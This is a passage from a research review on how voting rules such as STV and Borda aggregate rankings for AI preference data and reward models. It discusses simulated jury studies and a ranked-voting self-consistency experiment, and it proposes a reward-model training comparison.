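The two mixed-jury disagreements follow the pattern of the 55 ballots, where STV eliminated the compromise. On women's rights, STV most often chose a response that says heaven set man over woman and women should stay out of politics. Borda and Copeland chose one that supports giving women the vote in orderly steps because they earned it through war work. On marriage, STV's most frequent winner says the husband governs his household as a king governs the realm. Borda and Copeland chose a response that gives the final word to a husband who provides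 for his family and listens before he decides. STV was far from consistent on marriage, where its most frequent winner won only 41 percent of the time.

All four rules agreed in seven of the nine rows for single-century juries and in one of the three for mixed juries. Freedman suggests that the rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse, but the results only partly support this. The rules agreed on all three questions for the 20th-century juries, although these were almost as divided as the mixed ones. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings was 0.08 or 0.09 in the 20th-century juries, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 in the mixed juries. Both disagreements within a single century came from the 21st-century juries, whose correlations were 0.49 on marriage and 0.40 on witchcraft.

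Comparing only the most frequent winners also hides some disagreement. On women's rights, STV chose response 3 in 95 percent of 21st-century juries, and Borda chose it in 55 percent. The two rules must therefore have picked different winners in at least 40 percent of those juries, although the table lists the same most frequent winner for both.

Freedman deliberately included near-copies, but they are a poor test of vote splitting, plurality's weakness. Responses 4, 5 and 6 on women's rights make the same argument and have identical ratings, except that response 6 scores higher on loyalty. Any juror who values loyalty therefore prefers response 6 to the other two, so the three split few votes.

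Copies of a response may have affected Borda more. On marriage, responses 1 and 2 have identical ratings, so a juror has no basis for ordering them. If the program always put response 1 directly above response 2, a juror who preferred response 1 to response 9 would give response 1 a lead of at least two points, while a juror who preferred response 9 could give it a lead of only one. This would help explain why Borda chose response 1 in 94 percent of 21st-century juries, while Copeland chose response 9 most often, though in barely half of them.

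The results give little indication of how often real annotators would produce such differences. Freedman points out that the weights she chose largely determine which response a single-century jury prefers, and that three questions are too few for general conclusions. Her juries also vote after their reward functions have been trained, to select the response a user sees. A developer could train another reward model on the winners, but she did not try this.

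### Questions with a right answer

Another experiment compares STV and Borda on many more questions, with a language model supplying every ballot. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) instead asked for a ranked list of answers each time and combined eight lists with a voting rule.

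The experiments used six sets of questions. Three were multiple-choice, covering common sense, school science and algebra. The other three involved completing facts from WikiData, working out dates and unscrambling words. The experiments tested single-seat STV, Borda and reciprocal-rank voting, which gives an answer one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on.

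The table shows the average accuracy over the six sets, in percent.

| Model | Most frequent answer | STV | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.7 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
| Phi-3 4B | 67.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.0 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
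| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Phi-3 7B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 |

STV did better than Borda with all ten models, but only by 0.04 to 0.71 points, or 0.4 on average. Moving from single answers to ranked lists made a much bigger difference, with STV scoring 2.6 points higher on average than the most frequent answer and Borda scoring 2.2 points higher. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model, gained least, with STV adding only half a point.

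STV's small lead also depended on the test. On algebra, it beat Borda with eight of the ten models, by an average of 1.3 points. On WikiData, Borda beat STV with seven models and tied STV with one, and its average lead was 0.9 points. The algebra test has 254 questions, so STV's lead there was about three questions per model.

Wang and colleagues also measured ties for Llama 3 8B. STV tied on 3.8 percent of the common-sense questions and 4.3 percent of the WikiData questions, and Borda on 4.4 and 4.0 percent. The researchers broke ties using the probability the model assigned to each answer, which a developer with human rankings could not do.

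These questions have correct answers, and all eight ballots come from the same model, so the ballots differ because of randomness in how the model writes its answers rather than competing interests. The experiment therefore resembles a panel of annotators checking facts. It offers weak evidence that STV is at least as good as Borda at that job, and no evidence about how either rule handles people who want different things. The experiment also uses the votes only to select answers, not to train a reward model.

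### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on labels from an STV count. Freedman's juries use STV after reward modelling, and An and colleagues trained on artificial preferences with losses for other voting rules. OpenAssistant trained on labels from a different voting rule, ranked pairs, and had no comparison group.

The data for a direct test already exist. OpenAI's survey has nearly 1,000 prompts, each with four ranked responses and an average of about 17 annotators. In *coval world prefs*, the number of annotators per prompt ranges from four to about 1,010. Delemazure's rankings of AI-written statements could supply more cases.

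The first step would be to recount every prompt by STV, Borda, ranked pairs and plurality, which needs no training and very little compute. A researcher would record how often each pair of rules produces different winners or different full rankings, and how often STV requires drawing lots. The researcher should decide in advance how to treat ties within ballots, and repeating the count with only the tie-free ballots would show whether that choice matters.

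These figures need a baseline, which the researcher could get by repeatedly drawing new panels from each prompt's annotators and counting them by the same rule. If two panels counted by Borda choose different winners on 20 percent of prompts, a 5 percent difference between Borda and STV is small, and recruiting more annotators would probably help more than changing the rule.

The next step would be to train reward models that differ only in their labels, using the same starting language model, prompts, training settings and number of labels. Labelling the winner as better than each of the other three responses would give every rule three labels per prompt. Training several models for each rule, with different random seeds, would show how much the models vary by chance.

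The survey may be too small for this step. If STV and Borda disagreed as often as they do in the recounted elections, about one time in 16, they would choose different winners on only about 60 of the 986 prompts. Some 2,800 of the 2,958 labels would be the same under both rules, and the trained models would probably be hard to tell apart. The recount would show this before any models were trained. If disagreements were that rare, a researcher could collect more prompts of the kind that produced them, or train on a set that overrepresents them. Training on such a set could show how the choice of rule affects the model, but it would exaggerate the effect on ordinary data.

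In the last step, the trained models would score new responses to new prompts, and fresh annotators would rank the responses in cases where the models prefer different ones. Comparing the models by the average position of their chosen responses, a measure Hitzig and colleagues used to combine their rankings, favours a model trained on Borda labels almost by definition. Counting first places would tend to favour one trained on plurality or STV. Reporting both measures would be fairer, along with the share of annotators who rank the chosen response last and the results for each group of annotators.

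A separate test could check STV's main theoretical advantage, its resistance to near-copies. For some prompts, researchers would add reworded versions of one response, ask new annotators to rank the larger sets, and train each model again. If the resistance survives training, the STV-trained model's preferences should change less than the Borda-trained model's. Also training a model on ranked-pairs results would show whether any benefit is particular to STV.
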